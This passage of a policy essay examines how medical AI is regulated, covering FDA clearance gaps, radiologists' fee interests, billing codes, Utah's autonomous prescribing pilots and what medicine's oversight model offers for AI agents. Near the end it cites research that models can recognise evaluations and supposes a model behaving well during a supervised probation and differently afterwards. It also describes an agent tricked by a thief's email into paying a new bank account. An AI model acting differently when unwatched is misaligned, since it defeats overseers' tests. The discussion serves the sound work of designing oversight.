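The FDA's check has weaknesses too. A 510(k) clearance doesn't require a company to test its product on patients. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. It found a reported clinical study for 505 and none for 218, and the information was missing for the rest.

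Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. Other differences between the devices explain some of this gap, so it is weaker evidence for requiring studies than it first appears. For a typical device, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with wide margins of error. Recalls were much rarer for stand-alone software (2.1%) than for software combined with hardware (12.1%), and most of the products in this dispute are stand-alone software.

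*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices. Most of the recalls concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

Both sides can cite these recall figures. FDA review missed some faulty products, but more would presumably have reached hospitals without that review. The faults were found after sale, but recall counts leave out any that went unnoticed.

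The older products that companies compare their new ones to may also lack good clinical evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that the 510(k) route lets such gaps pass from one product to the next.

### Gaps in the checking after sale

Software sometimes performs differently in a new place. Christoph Wald of the ACR said this in Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*, and the RSNA told the FDA that many practices had found the same. Neither gave figures, but the difference has been measured in, for example, IDx-DR, an autonomous eye test that missed more disease in clinics than on laboratory images.

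Many hospitals would not detect such a difference. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports that 58.4% of 185 respondents to a 2022 survey did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. The researchers interviewed 16 American and European radiologists in 2024 and found that monitoring was still at an early stage. Most of those who monitored AI compared its results with reports by hand, and some vendors could not explain how to monitor their own products. The researchers had chosen radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so ordinary practices probably did less monitoring.

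Monitoring may have improved since. In December 2025, 2,321 facilities used the ACR's data platform, through which hospitals join Assess-AI. But the platform serves other registries too, so the number monitoring AI through it is smaller.

### Nobody pays for the checking

The ACR complained to the FDA that radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Its members feared that the exemption would move responsibility for safety from the FDA and the manufacturer to the hospital without any funding. A large hospital may be able to absorb the cost, but the ACR said most practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

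Joining Assess-AI costs between $1,500 and $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and sites, plus $500 for organisations new to the ACR's registries. The staff time probably costs most practices more, because somebody has to connect the systems and investigate the disagreements.

Harrison.ai's proposal would therefore have relied most on local checking in the small and rural practices the company hoped to help. These practices have the least money for checking and too few scans to detect missed disease. A registry could overcome the shortage of scans if enough practices joined. The ACR has asked the FDA to let manufacturers count registry participation towards their own monitoring duties, which would give them a reason to help pay for the registry.

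## Do the profession's rules protect patients or the profession?

The American College of Radiology (ACR) advises practices to monitor their AI and charges them a fee to join its registry. Its members, who are paid for each scan they interpret, want a doctor to confirm every AI result. Critics of this sign-off rule believe the profession is protecting its income.

### Who earns from a signature

Suppose a radiology practice reads 30,000 normal chest X-rays a year and earns $10 for each. If the hospital let software report them instead, the practice would lose $300,000 a year. The ACR's "qualified end-user" definition helps prevent that loss because it reserves the software for people who could read the image without it, and those are the people whose work the software might replace.

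In February 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR) urged the federal health department to support this arrangement by promoting national registries and, where appropriate, accreditation of practices. It gave its own registry, Assess-AI, as an example and described the accreditation programme it was developing. The ACR also wanted Medicare to recognise the time radiologists spend checking AI output. If the government agreed, radiologists could earn money from supervising the software, and the ACR from checking how they did it.

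Radiologists reply that they know how readings go wrong and that they are blamed when they do. There is also a shortage of radiologists, so the practice in the example could probably replace much of the lost $300,000 by reading other scans.

The point about expertise is strong, but the point about blame is weaker. A patient can sue a radiologist over a missed tumour, but not over a six-week wait because no radiologist was available. Doctors therefore have more reason to worry about bad readings than about scans left unread, even if they never think about their fees.

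### What a teeth-whitening case means for medical boards

American competition law already limits how far a profession can regulate its rivals. In the 2000s, non-dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the whiteners and others to stop, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board.

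A state can usually restrict competition without breaking federal antitrust law. In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the dental board claimed the same immunity, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. The Court held that a board controlled by people active in the profession it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decision, be able to veto or change it, and not work in the market concerned. Epstein Becker Green's *No State Action Antitrust Immunity for North Carolina Dental Board* notes that the board must also be following a clearly stated state policy to displace competition.

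Practising doctors hold most of the seats on many medical boards. If such a board banned software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself, the manufacturer could sue, arguing that doctors had shut out a competitor. If the board lost its immunity from competition law, the ban could still be legal, but the board would have to defend it, and a general appeal to safety might not be enough. The ban would be legally safer if a state official from outside the profession had reviewed the evidence and approved it.

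Boards can still discipline individual doctors. According to FTC staff guidance included in the California Board of Occupational Therapy's *Agenda Item 20* (2016), suspending one practitioner for poor work is unlikely to harm competition. A board could therefore act against a radiologist who signed reports without opening the images.

A dispute in Texas shows how a ban might fare. The Texas Medical Board adopted a rule that would have required doctors to examine many new patients in person before prescribing to them by telephone. Teladoc, which sells remote consultations, sued, and in 2015 a federal judge temporarily blocked the rule. The judge later refused to dismiss the case because the state did not seem to supervise the board closely enough. In 2017 the legislature allowed doctors to treat new patients remotely, and Teladoc dropped the case.

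Utah's medical board took little legal risk when it objected to the Doctronic pilot, because it could only advise the officials who made the decision. The dental ruling doesn't stop legislatures from restricting AI, so the ACR's draft bill would be harder to challenge than a similar rule from a board of doctors. The Cicero Institute's bills would let four non-clinical board members block a restriction. If those members worked for AI companies, the board would have a different conflict of interest.

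Specialty societies are private bodies and can't claim a state's immunity for their own policies. In 1987 a federal judge ruled in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* that the AMA had broken antitrust law by organising a boycott of chiropractors. The judge accepted that the AMA was genuinely concerned about unscientific treatment, but not that it had needed a boycott to address it. The ACR's voluntary guidance is much milder than a boycott, but the judge's reasoning suggests asking whether something less restrictive than sign-off, such as checking a random sample of cases, would protect patients as well.

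### The AMA's billing codes

A hospital may be allowed to use an AI product and still be unable to charge for it. Doctors and outpatient clinics bill for most services with Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, which the AMA owns and licenses. A panel convened by the AMA decides which services get a code. Another AMA committee, made up mostly of representatives from specialty societies, recommends how much Medicare should pay for each service compared with others. CMS makes the final decision but usually agrees. For 2027 it proposed accepting 88% of the committee's recommendations, according to the AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026).

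The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts medical software by what it produces:

| Class | What the software produces | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, with no score or conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, with no conclusion | Uses the measure in the patient's care |
| Autonomous, level I | A diagnosis or a recommended treatment | Decides whether to follow it |
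| Autonomous, level II | A recommendation that takes effect unless someone stops it | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it |
| Autonomous, level III | An action, such as a change of treatment, that it starts itself | Oversees the results and can intervene |

The panel revised these definitions in May 2026, effective 1 January 2027. The earlier text, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, left it to the doctor to contest what level III software did. The revision also requires a doctor or other qualified professional to review how well the software performs. So the AMA recognises software that acts alone, but has given doctors a larger role in supervising it.

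There are two main kinds of code for AI. Category III codes are temporary and fairly easy to get. According to the AMA's *Criteria for CPT® codes*, the service must have been used in people and meet one other criterion, such as support from a specialty's adviser or an approved study of the service. A full Category I code requires FDA clearance where the law demands it, use by many practitioners across the country, and published evidence that the service works. Since a 510(k) clearance doesn't require a clinical study, these criteria add a further check on products that have passed FDA review. But it can be hard for a product to become widely used while few insurers pay for it.

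The link with the FDA also gives doctors a reason to defend FDA review. When Harrison.ai asked for its exemption, the American College of Radiology warned that products without a clearance might have trouble getting Category I codes.

Most AI services start in Category III, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Few AI products have reached Category I, and even a full code doesn't oblige an insurer to pay. Cleerly's software for analysing plaque in the heart's arteries moved from Category III to Category I in January 2026 (Pennic, 2024, *AMA Approves CPT Code for Cleerly’s AI-Powered Solution*). The 2027 code set adds ten AI codes, bringing the total to 43, according to the AMA.

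A new code also can't duplicate a service that an existing code already covers. This is a problem for software that finds lung nodules on CT scans, because finding nodules is part of what Medicare already pays the radiologist to do. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026), the radiologist Lauren Nicola gives this possible duplication as a key reason Medicare is reluctant to pay. The rule keeps Medicare from paying twice, but it also encourages companies to build software that gives doctors something extra, like Cleerly's plaque measurements, instead of software that takes over part of their job.

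CMS has begun to question the AMA's role. In July 2026 it asked for comments on the AMA's "monopoly" over billing codes and on relying on a body with an "obvious conflict of interest" to recommend what doctors' services are worth. It also asked about alternatives to the system the AMA has run for six decades (Medical Economics, *CMS wants to know if the CPT coding monopoly is hurting*, 2026). In August a patients' group sued the AMA, arguing that codes required by law should be free to use (Pifer Parduhn, *Health advocacy group sues AMA to make billing codes public*, 2026). The AMA's president, Willie Underwood, defends a "physician-led" system as the most reliable way to describe the care doctors provide.

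CMS also proposed a more consistent way of paying for software that analyses medical data. Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* describes temporary payment categories for hospital outpatient departments. If CMS set more of these prices itself, doctors' organisations would have less influence over which AI makes money.

### A code for a test no doctor reads

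The AMA's panel has approved payment codes for work that no doctor does. CPT code 92229, in use since January 2021, covers retinal imaging with "autonomous analysis and report" at the point of care. Clinics can use it to bill for autonomous eye tests such as IDx-DR. Medicare at first let its regional contractors set the price, then introduced a national rate in 2022 that covers the clinic's costs and includes nothing for a doctor's work.

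The code made the test easier to bill for but did not lead to mass screening. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 billion claims from 2018 to mid-2023. Only two uses of AI had more than 10,000 claims each, one for coronary artery disease and the other for diabetic retinopathy. More than 30 million Americans have diabetes, so the eye test had reached very few of them. AI use was also higher in cities, in richer areas and near academic hospitals, although supporters of autonomous AI often say it will help places without specialists.

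The AI eye test had FDA authorisation, a billing code and no requirement for a doctor's signature, yet it spread slowly. This weakens the argument that signature requirements keep AI from patients. Clinics also have to buy a camera, train staff and find somewhere to send patients who test positive.

Where a clinic offers the AI test, the benefit can be large. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues report a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI test during a clinic visit completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. If a rule had required a specialist to read every image, many in the AI group might not have received an immediate result.

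### The first AI that radiologists adopted

Radiologists have not always resisted AI. In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CADe) system for mammography. The radiologist read the mammogram, the software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist looked again before deciding. In an early study of 12,860 women at one breast centre, the second look raised the number of cancers found by about a fifth.

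Medicare began paying extra for the use of computer-aided detection software in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The evidence for its benefit was already weakening. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) compared 43 facilities, seven of which had introduced the software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%, without a clear increase in cancers found.

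By 2015, computer-aided detection was costing Americans more than $400 million a year. A larger study published that year, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, by Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, examined more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% against 89.6%). The study was not a randomised trial, so other differences may explain part of that gap, but it found no evidence that the software made readings more accurate.

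The software had passed the FDA's most demanding review, and specialists were in charge of every reading, yet it took 17 years to establish that it did not help in ordinary practice. The doctors' review probably limited the damage, since the software marked so many harmless spots that it would have been useless alone. But keeping a doctor in charge didn't show whether the product was worth using, and facilities earned an extra payment for using it.

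Radiologists readily adopted software that left their work intact and brought in money, and many surely believed it helped patients. But payment depended on using the software, not on whether it worked. From 2017, new billing codes included the software in the price of the mammogram. The ACR now wants payment for AI to depend on demonstrated improvements in quality, efficiency or patients' outcomes, and warns against creating a separate code for every product.

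Researchers exposed the problem by linking mammograms to records of which women later developed cancer. A registry that only compared the software with radiologists' reports would not have revealed it.

### What happened when nurses did doctors' work

Doctors' organisations have long said that patients are safer when doctors supervise nurse practitioners. Researchers have been able to test the claim because states relaxed their supervision rules at different times.

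For routine care, the warning looks exaggerated. Mundinger, Kane and colleagues (2000), in *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians*, randomly assigned 1,316 patients to one or the other and found no significant difference in the two groups' health after six months. A 2018 Cochrane review of 18 randomised trials found that nurses working in place of primary care doctors probably achieved similar or better results.

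The restrictions also cost patients money. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) estimated that stricter rules on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's check-up by between 3% and 16%. It found no effect on infant mortality or on malpractice premiums, which should rise if care becomes more dangerous.

Emergency departments are a harder test. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, studied them at Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals where nurse practitioners could work without a doctor's supervision. They compared similar patients whose assignment to a nurse practitioner or a doctor depended partly on who was on duty. Nurse practitioners kept patients 11% longer, and more of their patients later had a preventable hospital stay. The AMA publicises the 11% figure on its website. But a randomly chosen nurse practitioner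 did better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time, so job title was a poor guide to an individual's performance.

In *The Demand for Healthcare Regulation*, McMichael (2017) found that states were more likely to keep restrictions on nurse practitioners and physician assistants when doctors' groups spent more on politics, and less likely when hospitals did. Hospitals employ these staff and save money when they work independently. Doctors may sincerely believe in the restrictions, but the pattern is what one would expect if both sides were also defending their finances.

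These studies suggest that the profession's warnings can be right about difficult cases but too broad for routine ones. They can't show whether software is safe, but if the same is true of AI, normal chest X-rays are a better candidate for autonomous reading than emergency scans.

### When good advice costs doctors money

A society's motives are easier to judge when its advice reduces its members' income. In 2012 the ACR joined Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which specialty societies listed tests and treatments that patients often don't need. All five of its recommendations were about imaging, including advice against scans for uncomplicated headaches and routine chest X-rays before surgery for healthy patients. Following them would reduce radiologists' work. By contrast, *Choosing Wisely — The Politics and Economics of Labeling Low-Value Services* (Morden, Colla and colleagues, 2014) reported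 that many other societies generally named services that other specialties provided.

The ACR's work on mammography is a mixed case. It started a voluntary accreditation programme in 1987, five years before Congress made accreditation compulsory. Members had to pay for it and could fail, which suggests a concern for quality, but the programme also brought the ACR income.

Pathologists accepted automated review of most routine blood results, but they still sign every biopsy report. Medicare generally pays them a fee for interpreting each biopsy and no separate fee for each routine blood test, so automating the blood tests cost them little. But their clinical reasons for treating the two differently explain the pattern just as well as the fees do.

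The two explanations are easier to separate in Britain, where the National Health Service pays most of its radiologists a salary. They don't lose a fee when somebody else reports an X-ray, and since the 1990s many hospitals have let trained radiographers, who are not doctors, do so. Brealey, Scally and colleagues (2005), in *Accuracy of radiographer plain radiograph reporting in clinical practice*, pooled the available studies and found that trained radiographers were about as accurate as radiologists. Yet the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) still considers autonomous AI poorly evidenced, so fees can't be the only reason for doctors' caution. In Australia, where many radiologists work in private practices that earn a fee for each scan, the radiologists' college is stricter and wants professionals involved however advanced AI becomes. The difference is consistent with the idea that money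 affects how much evidence doctors ask for, though two countries are too few to prove it.

The ACR could answer its critics by saying what evidence would change its mind. For example, it could name an error rate at which it would accept autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays, and let researchers with no stake in the result decide whether a product had met it. If the software passed, the ACR's members would lose the fees for reading those X-rays.

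## What this model offers for governing more autonomous AI

A radiologist can check what software reports about a normal chest X-ray because the software does one task and she can see the same image. Newer AI systems choose treatments or carry out long series of actions with nobody watching each one. People who write rules for these systems often ask for a "human in the loop", which sign-off provides in diagnosis. Whether sign-off would work elsewhere depends on conditions that hospitals can usually meet but other users of AI often can't.

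### When sign-off can work

To oversee a diagnostic AI, a doctor needs a discrete result to review, such as one report on one scan, and enough time to review it. She must also be able to judge the result herself, which is why the ACR wants users who could read the image without the AI. The correct diagnosis must be confirmed later in enough cases, for instance through a biopsy, for her to learn how often she is wrong. She must also risk a penalty, such as losing her licence, if she signs without looking.

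Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law for the 2027 session in which Utah officials have included several of these conditions. Under the draft, a review is "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluates each patient's output before it reaches the patient, and can change or reject it. A review doesn't count if the clinician has too many outputs to review, too little time or too little information. It also doesn't count if the clinician checks only a sample, checks afterwards, merely confirms that the system ran, or has to step in to stop an output that would otherwise go ahead.

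This is a demanding standard. A radiologist who has 30 seconds for each scan might fail it, even though her signature satisfies Medicare.

### Three systems

The table applies the five conditions to AI that reports normal mammograms, AI that diagnoses and prescribes, and an AI agent that takes many linked actions outside medicine.

| Condition | Normal mammograms | Diagnosis and prescribing | Agent outside medicine |
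|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete result | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Person able to judge it | Yes | Only if the AI collected the right facts | Sometimes |
| Time to judge it | Only by giving up the time saved | Only by giving up much of the time saved | Rarely |
| Truth that later emerges | Yes, but it can take two years | Often unclear | Sometimes never |
| Licence to lose | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

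Rechecking the mammograms that software calls normal takes a lot of time. Suppose one in 2,000 of them shows a cancer that a radiologist could see. If she spends a minute on each, she will read for about 33 hours to find one cancer, and she may look less carefully after so many normal images. A clinic with plenty of radiologists might think that worthwhile, but the software would then save it no reading time. A screening programme could instead check the software against records of which women later developed cancer, though it would learn of a fault late.

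A doctor who reviews the work of an AI that diagnoses and prescribes may be unable to judge the result. If she reads only a chatbot's notes, she can't respond to a symptom it never asked about. She would have to talk to the patient to be sure, and then the AI would have saved her little time. She may also never find out that she was wrong, because many patients recover despite the wrong treatment or stop taking it without telling anyone.

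Agents outside medicine may produce no discrete result at all. A hotel chain, for example, might use an agent to read suppliers' emails, compare prices, change orders and pay invoices. Suppose the agent accepts a supplier's new bank details from an email sent by a thief, then pays that supplier's invoice the next day. Each step looks reasonable, so a manager would have to connect the two to notice the fraud.

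The number of steps also matters. If the agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 18%, assuming the errors are independent. Checking each action for 30 seconds would take the manager 100 minutes, and automation bias would probably set in long before she finished. She could lose her job for approving a bad payment, but no licensing board would investigate her.

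A partial answer is to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying into a new account. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scheme for clinical AI that would allow this. They define five levels of autonomy, from providing information to managing care adaptively, and assign a level to each task and action instead of to the whole product. The most important distinction is whether a person must authorise the action in each case. An agent might therefore send appointment reminders by itself but wait for a doctor's approval before ordering a drug. The hotel example shows the weakness of this approach, because changing the bank details could look like harmless record-keeping to whoever assigned the levels.

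### What could work without checking every case

Medicine also governs some work that no professional checks case by case, such as the automatic release of blood results. Its methods for doing this may be more useful for governing AI agents than requiring a professional to sign off on each case.

One thing this model offers is a stated scope. The FDA authorises a device for an intended use, and Liu and Liu suggest an "automation scope of practice" that records what clinical software may do and under what conditions. A hotel that uses an AI agent to buy supplies could similarly limit it to orders under $2,000 from existing suppliers. Such limits can be easier to enforce on software than on people, because the hotel can withhold the passwords and payment rights the agent would need to exceed them. But people buy general-purpose agents partly for tasks they haven't thought of yet, which are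 hard to list in advance.

Somebody should also answer for the whole system, as a laboratory director does, and must have the power to switch it off. Without that power, they would be blamed for harm they couldn't stop. Utah's draft ties liability to control. When clinical AI acts before a clinician reviews its output, anyone who controls the system, including the developer, could face a malpractice claim as a healthcare provider. The patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. The draft would remove a defence that helped the developer in the HeartWise case, where the court found that it wasn't a healthcare provider. It might also make hospitals wary of such systems, since Nonalgorithmic notes that the text doesn't rule out treating a hospital that configures one as a controller.

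The accountable person can approve a rule instead of approving each result. A hotel manager, for example, might let an AI agent pay any invoice that matches an order, provided the goods have arrived and the supplier's bank details haven't changed in 90 days. She can first test the rule on last year's invoices. A laboratory's rule for potassium results works the same way. Nobody can read a neural network the way anyone can read these rules, so the rule has to be a separate check on what the AI proposes, and it will stop only the problems its author foresaw.

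Independent registries would be harder to copy for agents, because the ACR's relies on radiologists' reports. A registry for agents would need other evidence, such as complaints, or audits in which people redo a random sample of the work. It would also need information about the products. In medicine, that information is about to become harder to get, because from 28 December 2026 a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain this information before they use a tool.

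Regulators and users also need the power to suspend a system. Liu and Liu would withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. Downgrading is a useful alternative to suspension. If the hotel's agent started making mistakes, it could go back to proposing payments for a manager to approve, as long as the hotel still employed managers who could judge them.

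The remaining part of the model is supervised practice before independence. In October 2026 the AMA included a similar principle in its framework for AI agents, which requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026). Utah is already testing this approach with patients.

### Nolla Health's acne pilot

Nolla Health started a one-year pilot in Utah in October 2026 in which AI prescribes for adults with mild to moderate acne. The company describes it as the first American pilot in which a state regulator lets AI issue initial prescriptions, whereas Doctronic's AI only renews existing ones. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The AI scores the acne and chooses from eight approved topical treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the treatments'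 adverse effects are limited to local irritation or dryness.

Doctors do less checking as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan:

| Patients | What doctors review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
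| Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician | None given |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

The state has attached other conditions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may use the AI only as its written proposal describes, and all parties must sign any change. Nolla may not disclaim liability in its terms of service for harm from the AI's output, or imply that the state endorses the product. It must also send the state monthly reports. Utah has brought in outside evaluators for its new clinical pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).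 This time, members of the medical board helped develop the pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

Suppose everything goes well and no patient suffers a serious error. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows how much that would prove. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

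(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a pilot has no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%. If it has none in 500, the rate could still be about 0.6%, or 600 serious errors among 100,000 later users of the app. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the pilot couldn't show that. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 60% chance of not appearing among 500.

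The calculation also assumes that every patient carries the same independent risk, that later patients resemble earlier ones, that the software stays the same, and that somebody notices every serious error. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. If Nolla updated the AI after the 300th patient, only the last 200 patients would count as a test of the new version, and the limit would rise to 1.5%. If 25 of the 500 patients had very dark skin and the AI made no serious errors with them, its serious error rate for such patients could still be about 11%.

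The first 100 patients are a special problem, because two doctors can stop a bad prescription before it does any harm. A count of injured patients at that stage measures the AI and the doctors together. To learn about the AI alone, the state would have to count the dangerous prescriptions that the doctors blocked. If it counted only injuries, and the 500 includes the first 100, just 400 patients would have tested the AI by itself. (TechSpot's account implies that it does, while KSL describes about 500 further patients.)

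The agreement target is loose too. If the doctors agree with the AI in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 89%. They may also agree too readily if they see the AI's choice before making their own.

The pilot would probably miss a rare, severe allergic reaction, or a skin cancer that the AI mistook for acne and nobody diagnosed until a year later. Checking a sample of prescriptions wouldn't help much. If one prescription in 1,000 contained a serious error and Nolla treated 1,000 patients a month, the doctor checking 10% would come across an error about every ten months. The review of side effects would catch some more, but only those that patients noticed and reported.

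Ruling out a serious error rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a serious error. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. Those tests could rule out fairly rare errors, but only if somebody knew the right answer in each case and the cases resembled real patients.

For acne, the plan still seems reasonable because most mistakes would be mild and reversible. Utah requires more review for riskier drugs, as in its pilot with Legion, where an AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. A clinician must review the first 250 requests before they go to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, with agreement targets of 98% and 99% respectively, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. If clinicians found no errors in all 1,250, the upper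 limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.24%.

Fadul also sees promise for this kind of AI in radiology, where Nolla's numbers would be far too small. Among 500 women at a breast screening clinic, perhaps two would have cancer, so a program that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.6% of the time. The size of a radiology pilot would have to be judged by how many patients have the disease as well as by the total number of patients.

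Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to this kind of design in general, because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, and the objection is serious when the task involves a drug that can kill. But laboratories have released blood results with episodic review for years, so the objection can't be decisive for every task.

Nobody has settled how good the AI must be before doctors reduce their oversight. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a conference whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for software that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said, as Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*. Utah's draft law would keep AI that acts without meaningful review inside the state's sandbox. U.S. Senator Bill Cassidy has circulated a draft bill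 under which Medicare would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function by itself.

### An FDA for AI in general

Some scholars would apply the medical model to AI unrelated to health. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed requiring companies to get a federal agency's approval before selling certain algorithms. More recent proposals concern "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering approval regulation, in which a developer must satisfy a regulator before going ahead, but it sets out groundwork that governments should pursue before applying such a system to frontier models.

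Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs, is more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell find that the approval model fits AI badly in several ways. The product is hard to define when a company keeps changing an AI model and others build on it. Nobody can list all the harms in advance. Those harms may spread to people who never used the product, and many companies may have contributed to them. Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible, and they expect regulators to learn from better testing and from other kinds of AI rules.

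The comparison is weakest for very rare disasters. A drug company can give a drug to thousands of volunteers and count the side effects. A regulator worried that an AI could help somebody make a biological weapon can't wait for several such catastrophes to calculate a rate. By the rule of three, even 10,000 harmless uses would be consistent with a rate of one in 3,300. The regulator would have to rely on tests of what the model can do and on how well the company guards it.

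Under the 510(k) route, one lenient decision can benefit many later products. An agency for general AI could at least avoid this weakness by refusing to accept similarity to an earlier model as evidence of safety.

### Licences for developers and auditors

Other proposals copy the medical licence. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, pointed out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that societies license doctors and lawyers but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them. He suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), by the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, makes a fuller proposal in which AI engineers would need licences to build commercial products and would set professional standards for one another.

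A licence would give an engineer a reason to refuse an unsafe order, as it does for a doctor. But a doctor usually makes her own diagnosis, while hundreds of engineers may work on one model, and it could be impossible to tell whose decision caused a fault. Licensing the company, much as CLIA certifies laboratories, avoids this problem.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments set the goals and license private regulators, and that AI companies be required to buy oversight from one of them. American laboratories already choose among approved accreditors in a similar way. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. CMS guards against the same danger with laboratories by inspecting some of the accredited ones itself, which it can do because it has inspectors who understand laboratories.

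### Who would know enough?

Professional expertise is the hardest part of this model to copy. A medical board can ask an experienced radiologist whether a missed tumour was a reasonable mistake, because thousands of radiologists have read similar scans. No established profession has comparable experience of supervising AI agents. In 1999, the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers because it thought the idea premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. American engineering boards later offered a licensing exam in software engineering, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it in six years.

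Limited evidence needn't rule out licensing permanently. States were licensing doctors by the early twentieth century, when much of medical practice had little evidence behind it, and the standards improved later. But many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that sell it. If they made up a licensing board, they would have the same conflict of interest as the dentists who tried to stop cheap teeth whitening.

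Supervised practice also assumes that a candidate behaves much the same after the supervisor leaves. Doctors may be more careful when watched, and so may AI models. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, though less reliably than people could. A model that recognised its probation could behave well for all 500 patients and differently afterwards. Unannounced checks on real work after probation would be a better test than a longer probation.

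The other big difference from medicine is that copies of a model share its faults. Doctors can check each other because they often make different mistakes, but two copies of one model may make the same ones, so using one to check the other can add little. A long clean record doesn't help much either if a fault appears only when something changes, such as a common form. Every copy may then fail on the same day.

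Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals. It withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but the computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. A regulator with the power to suspend the product could hardly have acted faster. Sending the update to a small share of customers first would have limited the damage, and CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages.
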